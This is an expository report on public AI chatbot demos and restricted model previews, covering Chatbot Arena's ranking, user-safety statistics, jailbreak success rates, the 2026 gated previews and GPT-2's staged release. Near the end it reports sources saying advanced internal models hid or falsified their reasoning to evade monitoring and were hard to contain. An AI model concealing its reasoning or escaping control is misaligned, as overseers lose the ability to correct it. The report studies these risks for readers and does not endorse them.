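Another, more general objection to such restrictions is that the views in question are already in print. Anyone can walk into a large library, or search a digitised one, and read respectable writers in 1913 explaining why women should not vote. Few people think libraries should admit only approved researchers to those shelves, so it seems odd to be stricter about a model merely trained on such books.

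The best reply is that a chatbot, unlike a book, responds to its user, so the harm depends on who the user is, as it did with Alana's story about Santa Claus. A woman who reads an old treatise on the female mind finds an argument addressed to people long dead, but a chatbot may apply the same argument to her when she mentions her plans to study engineering.

A chatbot also removes much of what helps people judge an old text. A book has an author, a date and a publisher, and a reader can look up what critics wrote about it. A chatbot's reply is new text that nobody in 1913 wrote. If someone copied it into a social media post, readers could mistake it for a quotation from the period or for the opinion of the university that made the model. Göttlich and colleagues also report the scholar Ahmad's warning that such models depend on which texts survived and were digitised. The models represent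 published writing, which leaves out most of what ordinary people thought.

A model whose knowledge stops in 1913 also poses risks unrelated to prejudice. It has no information about antibiotics, and would answer a question about an infected wound as confidently as a medical manual of the period. Most visitors would know not to follow its advice, but a child using the page for homework might not.

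These differences are a stronger reason for precautions than for keeping the public out. Someone who visits a page advertised as a chatbot from 1930 expects old-fashioned opinions, and is less likely than a general chatbot's user to mistake them for current advice. One forum commenter argued that history helps people see how far their own "obviously correct" views depend on the time they live in. A conversation with the chatbot may show this to people who would never read a treatise.

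Conversation might even be the wrong format for the historians. Another commenter thought it distorted the sources and hid the most valuable parts unless the user happened to ask about them, and would have preferred a systematic presentation of the data. Researchers could get closer to that by asking models with different cutoff dates the same fixed list of questions many times and comparing the answers, which would require the models but not a public chat page. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) presents a related view, that language models are themselves historical texts, which would mean historians could study them as well as interview them.

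A developer who wanted to serve both groups could give historians the unfiltered weights and put a filter on the public page. But filtering out the racism would give a false picture of 1913, and the visitors who knew least about the period would be the most likely to believe it. Showing a notice wherever the filter had removed something would be more honest. Participants in the study of BlenderBot 3's interface found such notices helpful, and here visitors would also learn something true about the period from them.

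## Chatbot Arena, 2023–2026: a university demo that stayed open

Stanford closed Alpaca's chat page in March 2023, but by that summer the public could talk to a larger version of Alpaca on a site run by LMSYS, a research group with members at Berkeley and several other universities. The site also hosted a demo of LMSYS's own chatbot, Vicuna. LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena on the site in April 2023 to let visitors compare chatbots from many developers without knowing which is which. The site is still open under the name Arena, and belongs to a company that investors valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

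### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a message, and the site sends it to two chatbots labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor reads both replies, can continue the conversation, and then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also choose a named model to talk to, but those conversations don't affect the ranking.

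Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Each chatbot has a score $s$, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Leaving ties aside, suppose A wins 200 of 300 battles against B, and B wins 225 of 300 against C. A's odds against B are two to one, so its score is ln 2, or 0.69, above B's. B's odds against C are three to one, so its score is ln 3, or 1.10, above C's. A therefore leads C by 1.79, and the formula predicts that A would win about 86% of battles against C, even if the two have never been matched. Real votes never fit together this neatly, so a computer finds the scores that best fit all the results. Arena publishes them on a scale like that of chess ratings,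 where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

A single score doesn't show how much a model's results vary by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a Llama 2 model on 30 messages from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. If fewer programmers visited the site, GPT-4's overall lead would shrink even though neither model had changed.

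### Why the method needs strangers

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. A closed panel could have cast as many votes. Experts who checked the facts in both replies took three to five minutes per battle, so a hundred experts could have done it in about 160 hours each. Paying them would be expensive for a university but not for a large AI company.

A panel would have more trouble supplying new questions. Fixed tests lose their value when the questions get into models' training data, and a hundred people would soon start repeating themselves. Developers could also learn what those particular people liked. Chiang and colleagues sorted the site's messages by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest containing only 1% of the messages.

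Researchers can also use the site to study the voters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the site's votes to investigate whether people's standards rise over time. Such a study requires a large and changing public to judge the same fixed models over many months without knowing which models they are judging.

However, visitors are worse than experts at noticing mistakes. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, judge 160 battles that visitors had already judged. Visitors agreed with an individual expert 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of this gap to visitors overlooking factual errors or making other mistakes. Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to a small Llama 2 model in 81% of battles, and the experts did so in 87% to 89%.

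A closed panel would therefore be better for finding out which chatbot is more accurate. The open site is better for measuring what many different people ask for and like, although Chiang and colleagues expected most of its visitors to be AI hobbyists and researchers.

Open voting also lets people vote carelessly or dishonestly. In a small trial of a method for detecting unusual voting patterns, the strict version caught 13 of 25 abnormal users and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users.

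### What visitors agree to

In 2023 visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept terms of use that let LMSYS publish their conversations. OpenAI's moderation service, which Stanford had used for Alpaca, flagged about 3% of requests in the voting data.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a million of the site's conversations as *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. They tried to remove conversations containing personal information, but kept the unsafe ones so that others could study them.

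WildChat, another free chat service that academics opened in the same month, asked for consent more clearly. It gave visitors access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their conversations. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe a consent screen followed by a second message that asked only about publication. Before publishing the conversations, they used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details in ten languages. They also replaced internet addresses with codes, though they acknowledged that researchers could still use the codes to link one person's conversations.

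Arena now operates on commercial terms. Its *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) limits use to adults, warns that replies may be inaccurate or inappropriate, and prohibits sexual or offensive content and personal information. Arena may monitor conversations but does not promise to. Users give Arena a permanent licence to make money from what they type, and agree that the companies whose models answer them may have no duty to keep it confidential.

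That last condition matters more on Arena than on an ordinary chat page. A visitor who ignores the rules and describes a medical problem sends it to two companies and learns their names only after voting. The visitor also can't consider a model's reputation for bad medical advice, because the test works only if they don't know which model they are using.

### What the public typed

The LMSYS collection contains conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. They came from about 210,000 internet addresses, a rough count of users. Zheng and colleagues ran every message through OpenAI's moderation service and counted a conversation as unsafe if the service flagged any message from the user or the chatbot. By that measure, 54,427 conversations, or about 5%, were unsafe. Nearly two-thirds of these were flagged for sexual content, and 863 for self-harm. The self-harm category includes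 fiction, so this figure can't be used to count visitors in danger.

The true share of harmful messages was probably higher, because Zheng and colleagues found many that the service had missed. They labelled 110 difficult messages to test an updated version of the service, which scored 0.36 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4.

The next table shows the share of each model's conversations in which the service flagged something the user or the model wrote. The last column comes from a separate test in which Zheng and colleagues gave several models the same 50 *jailbreaks*, messages designed to get around a model's safety training.

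| Model | Conversations | User flagged | Model flagged | Jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 66% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 74% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% | not reported |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 34% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% | 18% |

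Users sent flagged messages to Llama 2 almost as often as to the smaller Vicuna, but Vicuna's replies were flagged about 15 times as often. For these two models, training affected the rate of flagged replies much more than users did. Three-quarters of the jailbreaks worked on the larger Alpaca. Stanford closed its own page, but that did little to keep the public away from this kind of model because another university group was willing to host it.

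The figure for the larger Vicuna is strange. People looking for sexual content may have learned that this model would write it, or a few users may have sent the same messages thousands of times. Zheng and colleagues didn't remove duplicates, and they found groups of near-identical messages that scripts may have sent.

WildChat's first large release covers April 2023 to May 2024 and contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. Zhao and colleagues checked the messages for toxicity with two classifiers, one from OpenAI and a free one called Detoxify. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of users' messages and 6.58% of the chatbot's, while both flagged only 3.73% and 2.50%. The researchers read some of the messages that only one classifier had flagged and judged most of them toxic, so the higher figures are probably more accurate.

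WildChat's 10% is a share of messages and the LMSYS collection's 5% is a share of conversations, so the two are not comparable. When Zhao and colleagues applied OpenAI's moderation service to messages from both, it flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a small sample from LMSYS. WildChat's users may have been different. Its chatbot required no account, people had shared its address on Reddit, and the researchers suspected that anonymity attracted users who wanted toxic content. Neither figure is comparable to the 30% of BlenderBot 3's users whom Meta classed as adversarial, because Meta used a different definition.

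"Toxic" is also a poor word for much of this content. OpenAI's service classified nearly 89% of the toxic messages from WildChat's users as sexual, and an adult who asks for an erotic story may break a company's rules without hurting anyone.

A small number of people can produce a lot of the abuse. Zhao and colleagues found that only 211 users had used one jailbreak for sexual content 3,903 times, and that it worked 62% of the time. Many jailbreaks were exact copies of texts circulating online, so a developer could find and test them before opening a demo.

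More recent studies have mostly reused these two collections rather than studying a new group of users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations from the LMSYS collection and found that adversarial and explicit messages tended to come early. People who visit a site to test chatbots may try to break them first, which ordinary users have less reason to do. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) removed the adversarial and explicit conversations from WildChat before studying everyday use.

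WildChat has become less useful as a record of public use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a newer release with conversations up to July 2025. Even after removing 677,000 conversations, its researchers had 2.5 million from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 per address, compared with five in the first release. Anyone with a script can use a free, anonymous chat page for free computing, and the researchers found huge spikes in traffic that did not look like conversation. They discarded everything from September 2024 onwards.

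### The dispute over the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena's ranking became important to AI companies, which gave them a reason to look for advantages. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles involving 243 models and accused the site of favouring large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. Companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each scored, and publish only the best. They identified 27 such versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and none from academic laboratories. They also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could later use.

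Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, because some of the highest scores are partly due to luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

In its reply, Arena pointed out that the margins of error on those two scores overlapped. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It calculated that testing 50 versions would raise the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues had found a much larger effect in a simulation, which Arena dismissed because they had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. Their paper also reports the simulation's results inconsistently,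 giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Arena is probably right that luck matters little in the long run. The scores of the two identical models had margins of error of about ±20 points. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, equivalent to winning 53% of battles against an equal opponent. More votes would correct this error, but until then it could move a model up several places.

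Testing several versions of a model also gives a company an advantage that doesn't depend on luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of another model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. A company that tests 27 versions can find the one voters like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage because voters do prefer that version. Arena replied that helping developers find their best model is good, which is true if voters like the version because it is better. But visitors miss factual errors, and OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 had also pleased the users who tried it.

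Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response avoided the question of companies hiding their worse scores. If Arena published the score of every version a company tested, readers could see whether the company's top score came from a single attempt or was the best of 27.

The two sides also disagreed about who received the site's data, mostly because they counted different things. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of it, while fully open-source models, whose training data and code are public as well as their weights, had received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues had listed models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%, and their two figures add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

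When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that the test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live site. Even so, it suggests that a company can make its model better at answering Arena's visitors without making it much better in general.

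Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and to state that developers may test several versions. It also said that if a company tested more than 10 versions at once, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not promise to publish the scores of the rejected versions.

### From project to company

The project became a company in April 2025, the same month Singh and colleagues published their criticism. According to Sacra, the company raised $100 million the following month from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. Lightspeed's *Arena* lists three of the researchers behind the 2024 paper as the company's chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman.

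LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (Cooley, *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A*, 2026). By June its paid evaluations had reached annualized revenue of $100 million (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

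Arena released an Alignment Index along with that funding. According to 杨 (2026), in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, the index ranks models by how often they do things nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished work they haven't done. It partly answers an old criticism, which Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, that their ranking measured helpfulness and overlooked safety.

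Arena says the industry needs a neutral third party, but it now earns its money from some of the companies it ranks, much as credit-rating agencies take fees from the firms whose debt they grade. This makes the unpublished scores harder to defend, though it doesn't prove that Arena favours those companies.

### Does the research purpose still justify it?

The original case for the site was strong. Most of the models were already available elsewhere, so showing them to more people added only a little risk, and the site gave other researchers a million complete conversations. Alpaca, however, was not available elsewhere, at least to people who could not install it.

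Both parts of that case are weaker now. Arena's *FAQ* says developers offer unreleased models on the site under codenames, often before the models appear anywhere else. Untrusted users may first encounter such a model on Arena, and nearly all of the public's exposure to it comes through the site. Arena still publishes some of users' messages and votes, but the FAQ says it does not release full conversation logs. Arena also shares de-identified conversations privately with developers.

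There is still a good argument for testing unreleased models this way. A company that finds a fault on Arena can fix it before releasing the model to hundreds of millions of people. Arena's visitors come to compare chatbots and see two replies side by side, so they are less likely than ChatGPT's users to trust either one completely. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering update did not let people compare replies this way.

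This argument justifies the test only if the developer looks for faults as well as collecting votes. The FAQ mentions no safety test that a codenamed model must pass before the public sees it. Developers may run their own tests, but visitors can't tell who the developer is or whether it ran any.

Arena could ask visitors whether they want to try unreleased models, require developers to describe their safety tests beforehand, and publish every version's score afterwards. Some developers would probably go back to testing in private. The ranking of released models would continue without them, because it depends only on the public's questions and votes, but Arena would lose some of the customers who now fund it.

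## The restricted previews of 2026: models withheld because of what users could do with them

Developers put codenamed models on Arena to learn what strangers think of them. But in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google temporarily let only approved organisations use some of their strongest models.

Developers restricted the 2026 previews because of a different worry from the one that had kept Meena off the web. Tay, Galactica and Tessa did harm by giving hateful, false or unsafe replies. The 2026 models are good enough at finding flaws in software that an accurate reply can be dangerous. A hospital's security engineer and a criminal who plans to hold the hospital to ransom could both use a correct list of the weak points in its patient records system.

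A safety classifier can't easily separate these two people, because the right answer to both is the same. The developer needs to know who is asking, and visitors to an open demo are untrusted users by definition. A very low failure rate is also less reassuring than it was for BlenderBot 3, because most of that chatbot's inappropriate replies reached one reader each, while one successful attack on a bank could hurt many customers who have never used a chatbot.

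| Model | Limited access began | Who could use it | Who chose them | When the public got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 11 outside partners and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic | Never, but a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, followed on 9 June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Selected partners, then nobody, then a small group of defenders | Anthropic, later with government approval | Never |
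| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | About 20 customers | OpenAI, with government approval | 9 July |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Members of a Google programme with over 650 organisations | Google | 13 October, for paying users |

### Mythos Preview and the head start

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the launch partners for Claude Mythos Preview, which include Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The other organisations build or maintain critical software. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of *zero-days*, flaws that a program's makers don't know about. According to Paul, Weiss' *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, Anthropic also told the US government about the model and judged that it could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws.

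Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix their flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. At the listed price of $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the full amount would buy 800 billion.

Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and the tests it went through. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card without selling the model, and that it announced no plans to sell this model.

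Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company went from believing no existing safeguards were sufficient to offering a public version. The two decisions can be reconciled because Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 at the same time without Fable's safety classifiers, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that only selected Glasswing partners could use it at first.

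The effect of the nine weeks is harder to judge, because a flaw that a defender has found but not fixed is still open to attack, and fixing software usually takes longer than finding the fault. Anthropic could publish the share of the flaws found by its partners that software makers had fixed by 9 June. If the share was small, the public's protection on that day depended almost entirely on Fable's safeguards.

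### The withdrawal of Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, Anthropic received a government directive prohibiting any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either new model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

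The directive did not mention American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this an escalation in the use of export controls and advised other companies to consider whether they could check their own users' nationality.

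The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It distinguished a *universal jailbreak*, which gets past a model's safeguards very broadly, from a narrow one, which works only in specific circumstances. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

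Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It found that other public models could detect the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company argued that probably no developer can currently make a model that fully resists jailbreaks, and that if one narrow failure were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

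This argument is strong if the demonstration showed the most an attacker could get from Fable. But Fable was much more capable than its public rivals, so someone who got past its safeguards might have found more serious flaws with more effort. The government could have tested this by giving a jailbroken Fable and a rival model the same software, containing serious flaws known only to the testers. If Fable found no more of them than the rival did, withdrawing it did not make anyone safer.

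In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former head of security at Facebook, as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had any factual basis. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He thought the withdrawal would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

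Stamos could judge only the evidence he had seen, and the government may have had more. But officials who take a product away from the public should be able to give its maker more than the verbal evidence Anthropic says it received.

The officials' public replies did not address his point. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for coming to Washington in April and alarming everyone about Mythos. Sacks conceded there was "some truth" in the warning, since the model did have advanced abilities. Those abilities are a reason to be careful with Mythos, but don't explain what was wrong with Fable.

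On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable stayed offline. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, but if the danger depends on the user, giving a powerful tool to a few dozen known security teams may well be safer than giving a restricted one to millions of strangers.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that the company had agreed to a set of security commitments, and the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that it had added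 safeguards. This does not settle who was right in June, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to accept the government's terms even if it considered them unnecessary. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

Anthropic has since kept the two-level arrangement. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Subscribers and developers can use the latest public version, Fable 5.2.

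### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's list

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners.

Accounts differ slightly on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, whereas O'Brien reported that the Trump administration had approved about 20 customers. Approval would mean that officials could remove names from the list, not just see it. OpenAI had not identified the customers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had turned anyone down.

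Sol had not crossed OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber risk. In tests on two web browsers, it had found bugs but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also gave its own reason for moving gradually, warning that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI would have released Sol to everyone that day if the government had not intervened.

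Sol had several layers of protection. OpenAI had trained it to refuse prohibited requests, and classifiers checked each reply as the model wrote it. If they found a likely violation in a high-risk case, the system could pause while a larger model reviewed the conversation. OpenAI could then look for suspicious patterns across the user's other conversations. This helps distinguish the hospital engineer from the criminal, because even if they ask identical questions, their other conversations probably differ.

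OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether these layers interfered with legitimate work. Twenty customers can answer that fairly well, because they will complain when the system blocks something they need. They are a poor test of whether the layers stop attackers, because trusted partners have as little reason to attack Sol as the volunteers in Microsoft's user studies had to attack Tay. For that, OpenAI relied on other tests, including testing by outside experts and a search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

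OpenAI accepted the arrangement but did not want government approval of this kind to become "the long-term default". It said the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Most defenders were not among the 20 customers, and every week they waited helped attackers who already had other tools.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic had made a similar complaint two weeks earlier, although it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. It asked for a transparent, fair and clear statutory process based on technical facts.

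The White House replied that it was continuing to work with the developers. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that allowed the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, but officials were still working out the details. Other developers might reasonably have doubted how voluntary a request was, because Anthropic had just lost its newest product.

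*Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a notice on OpenAI's forum, gave 9 July as the date for the wider release. The preview therefore lasted 13 days, and for this model it did not become the long-term default that OpenAI had feared.

### Gemini 4 Argon

When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it was already taking part in the government's voluntary process. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Google gave officials early access to the model but withheld it from the public to keep hackers from misusing it. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) adds that the company was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

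Outside Google, only members of its Fairwind Program could use Argon. The programme had opened on 3 September and already had more than 650 member organisations, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Google selected the members, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on applicants' security history and ethical record. It lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies as examples of high-priority defenders.

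Fairwind members also got a version of Argon without its cyber safeguards. In 2022, Google had limited both who could use AI Test Kitchen and what they could ask LaMDA there. With Fairwind, it checked users more carefully and restricted the model less, which is more sensible when the users are experts with a job to do.

Each additional member makes a lapse more likely, as with the researchers Meta approved for Llama. Suppose each organisation independently had a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its account during a preview. The chance of at least one lapse would be about 2% with Sol's 20 customers, 5% with the 50 or so organisations in Glasswing, and 48% with Fairwind's 650. Google tries to reduce the risk by requiring individual logins that resist phishing, prohibiting members from sharing access, and making them track what their employees do. It can also revoke a member's access.

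At launch, Google gave no date for general access, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. General access came 13 days later, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a subscription to one of Google's paid AI plans, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*. Google kept Fairwind open after the public release, and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that Google was adding hundreds more partners.

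### Who counts as a researcher

Mythos Preview was not a research-only release in the usual sense, although Anthropic and its cloud partners called it a "gated research preview". The Zurich team wants historians to study Ranke-4B itself, whereas Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to study their own software. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) promoted it to security teams as a way to speed up defensive work. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry, but most of those lessons would presumably concern software flaws and their fixes.

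Google's rules permit academic research, but they restrict Fairwind's specialised cyber model to an organisation's own security teams, its incident responders and the people who test its defences. A university might qualify through its computer security office, but a psychologist there who wanted to study whether the model flatters its users would not.

Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the developers' experiments, just as they couldn't with Meena. Public versions such as Fable help, but their safeguards make it hard to tell how the underlying model behaves. The June directive would have excluded foreign scholars, including those at American universities, even from the public version.

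Outsiders did examine these models. Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations tested Fable, and OpenAI hired independent experts to test Sol. These tests were serious, but the testers' main task was to get past the safeguards, and the developers had invited them. Solaiman and colleagues warned that inviting testers can let unexpected faults go unnoticed.

Security is a good reason not to give every academic an unrestricted model, but it hardly justifies admitting hundreds of companies and almost no one who studies the models themselves. If Google let in 20 university laboratories on the terms it gives security teams, Fairwind's membership would grow by about 3%. The laboratories would use Argon on Google's servers, so Google could watch for misuse and revoke their access. Google would also get independent findings about a model it sells to the public.

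### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

In all these cases, the developer either released the model within weeks or sold the public a version with more safeguards. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released at all. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates.

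These employees are worried about control as well as misuse. The sources said the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders believe researchers can solve these problems, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

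Two dozen sources cannot show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees, and those who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter. An anonymous survey of each company's technical staff would give a better estimate. Still, the companies' leaders have expressed similar concerns. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

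One proposal is to keep future models of this kind for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company is responsible for its models from training onward, including when it uses them itself. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

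Anthropic is right about models that may act against their developers' wishes. Keeping a model internal keeps it away from criminals who would misuse it. It protects much less against harm from the model itself, since employees may run it on company systems with access to valuable code and the internet. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to unreleased models.

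The same answer would be a poor argument for releasing such a model, because a public release keeps the risks of internal use and adds untrusted users. If a model is too hard to control to release publicly, the company also has to justify letting its own staff use it, and may need to restrict or stop that use.

Some people favour a compromise in which companies keep the models but share what they produce. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) describes this as offering products for work, science and other fields without giving broader access to the model's power. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check the proof without using the model, but few other products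 would be as easy to check. For example, a customer who buys software written by such a model would need to check it for hidden flaws, and the unreleased model might be the best tool for finding them.

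## Norms and laws for deciding on a demo, tested against the cases

AI researchers began arguing in 2019 about whether to withhold a language model, and who should decide, over OpenAI's GPT-2. That model was far weaker than any that developers restricted in 2026. Researchers have since written lists of questions for developers to answer before they open a demo, and lawmakers have made some precautions compulsory.

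### GPT-2 and who should decide

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions, about 8% of the size of the largest. The company's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that larger versions tended to write coherent text more reliably, and that OpenAI feared people would misuse them. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the company did not adopt the term "staged release" until May. It released the largest version in November.

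Outside researchers studied GPT-2 in the meantime. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of its text at 6.07 out of 10 for the second-smallest version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

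The delay did not solve the problem of recognising machine-written text. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's output. But if it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one text in 100 came from GPT-2, people would have written about 84% of the texts it flagged. OpenAI acknowledged that the detector was not accurate enough to use alone, but still released the model.

OpenAI also had limited control over the timetable. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated the model, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI had weighed the risks of publishing each version, but in May someone outside the company, Adam King, had let anybody with a browser use the versions released so far through a web page called Talk to Transformer.

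The staged release was probably more useful as practice for later releases than as protection against misuse. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a precedent.

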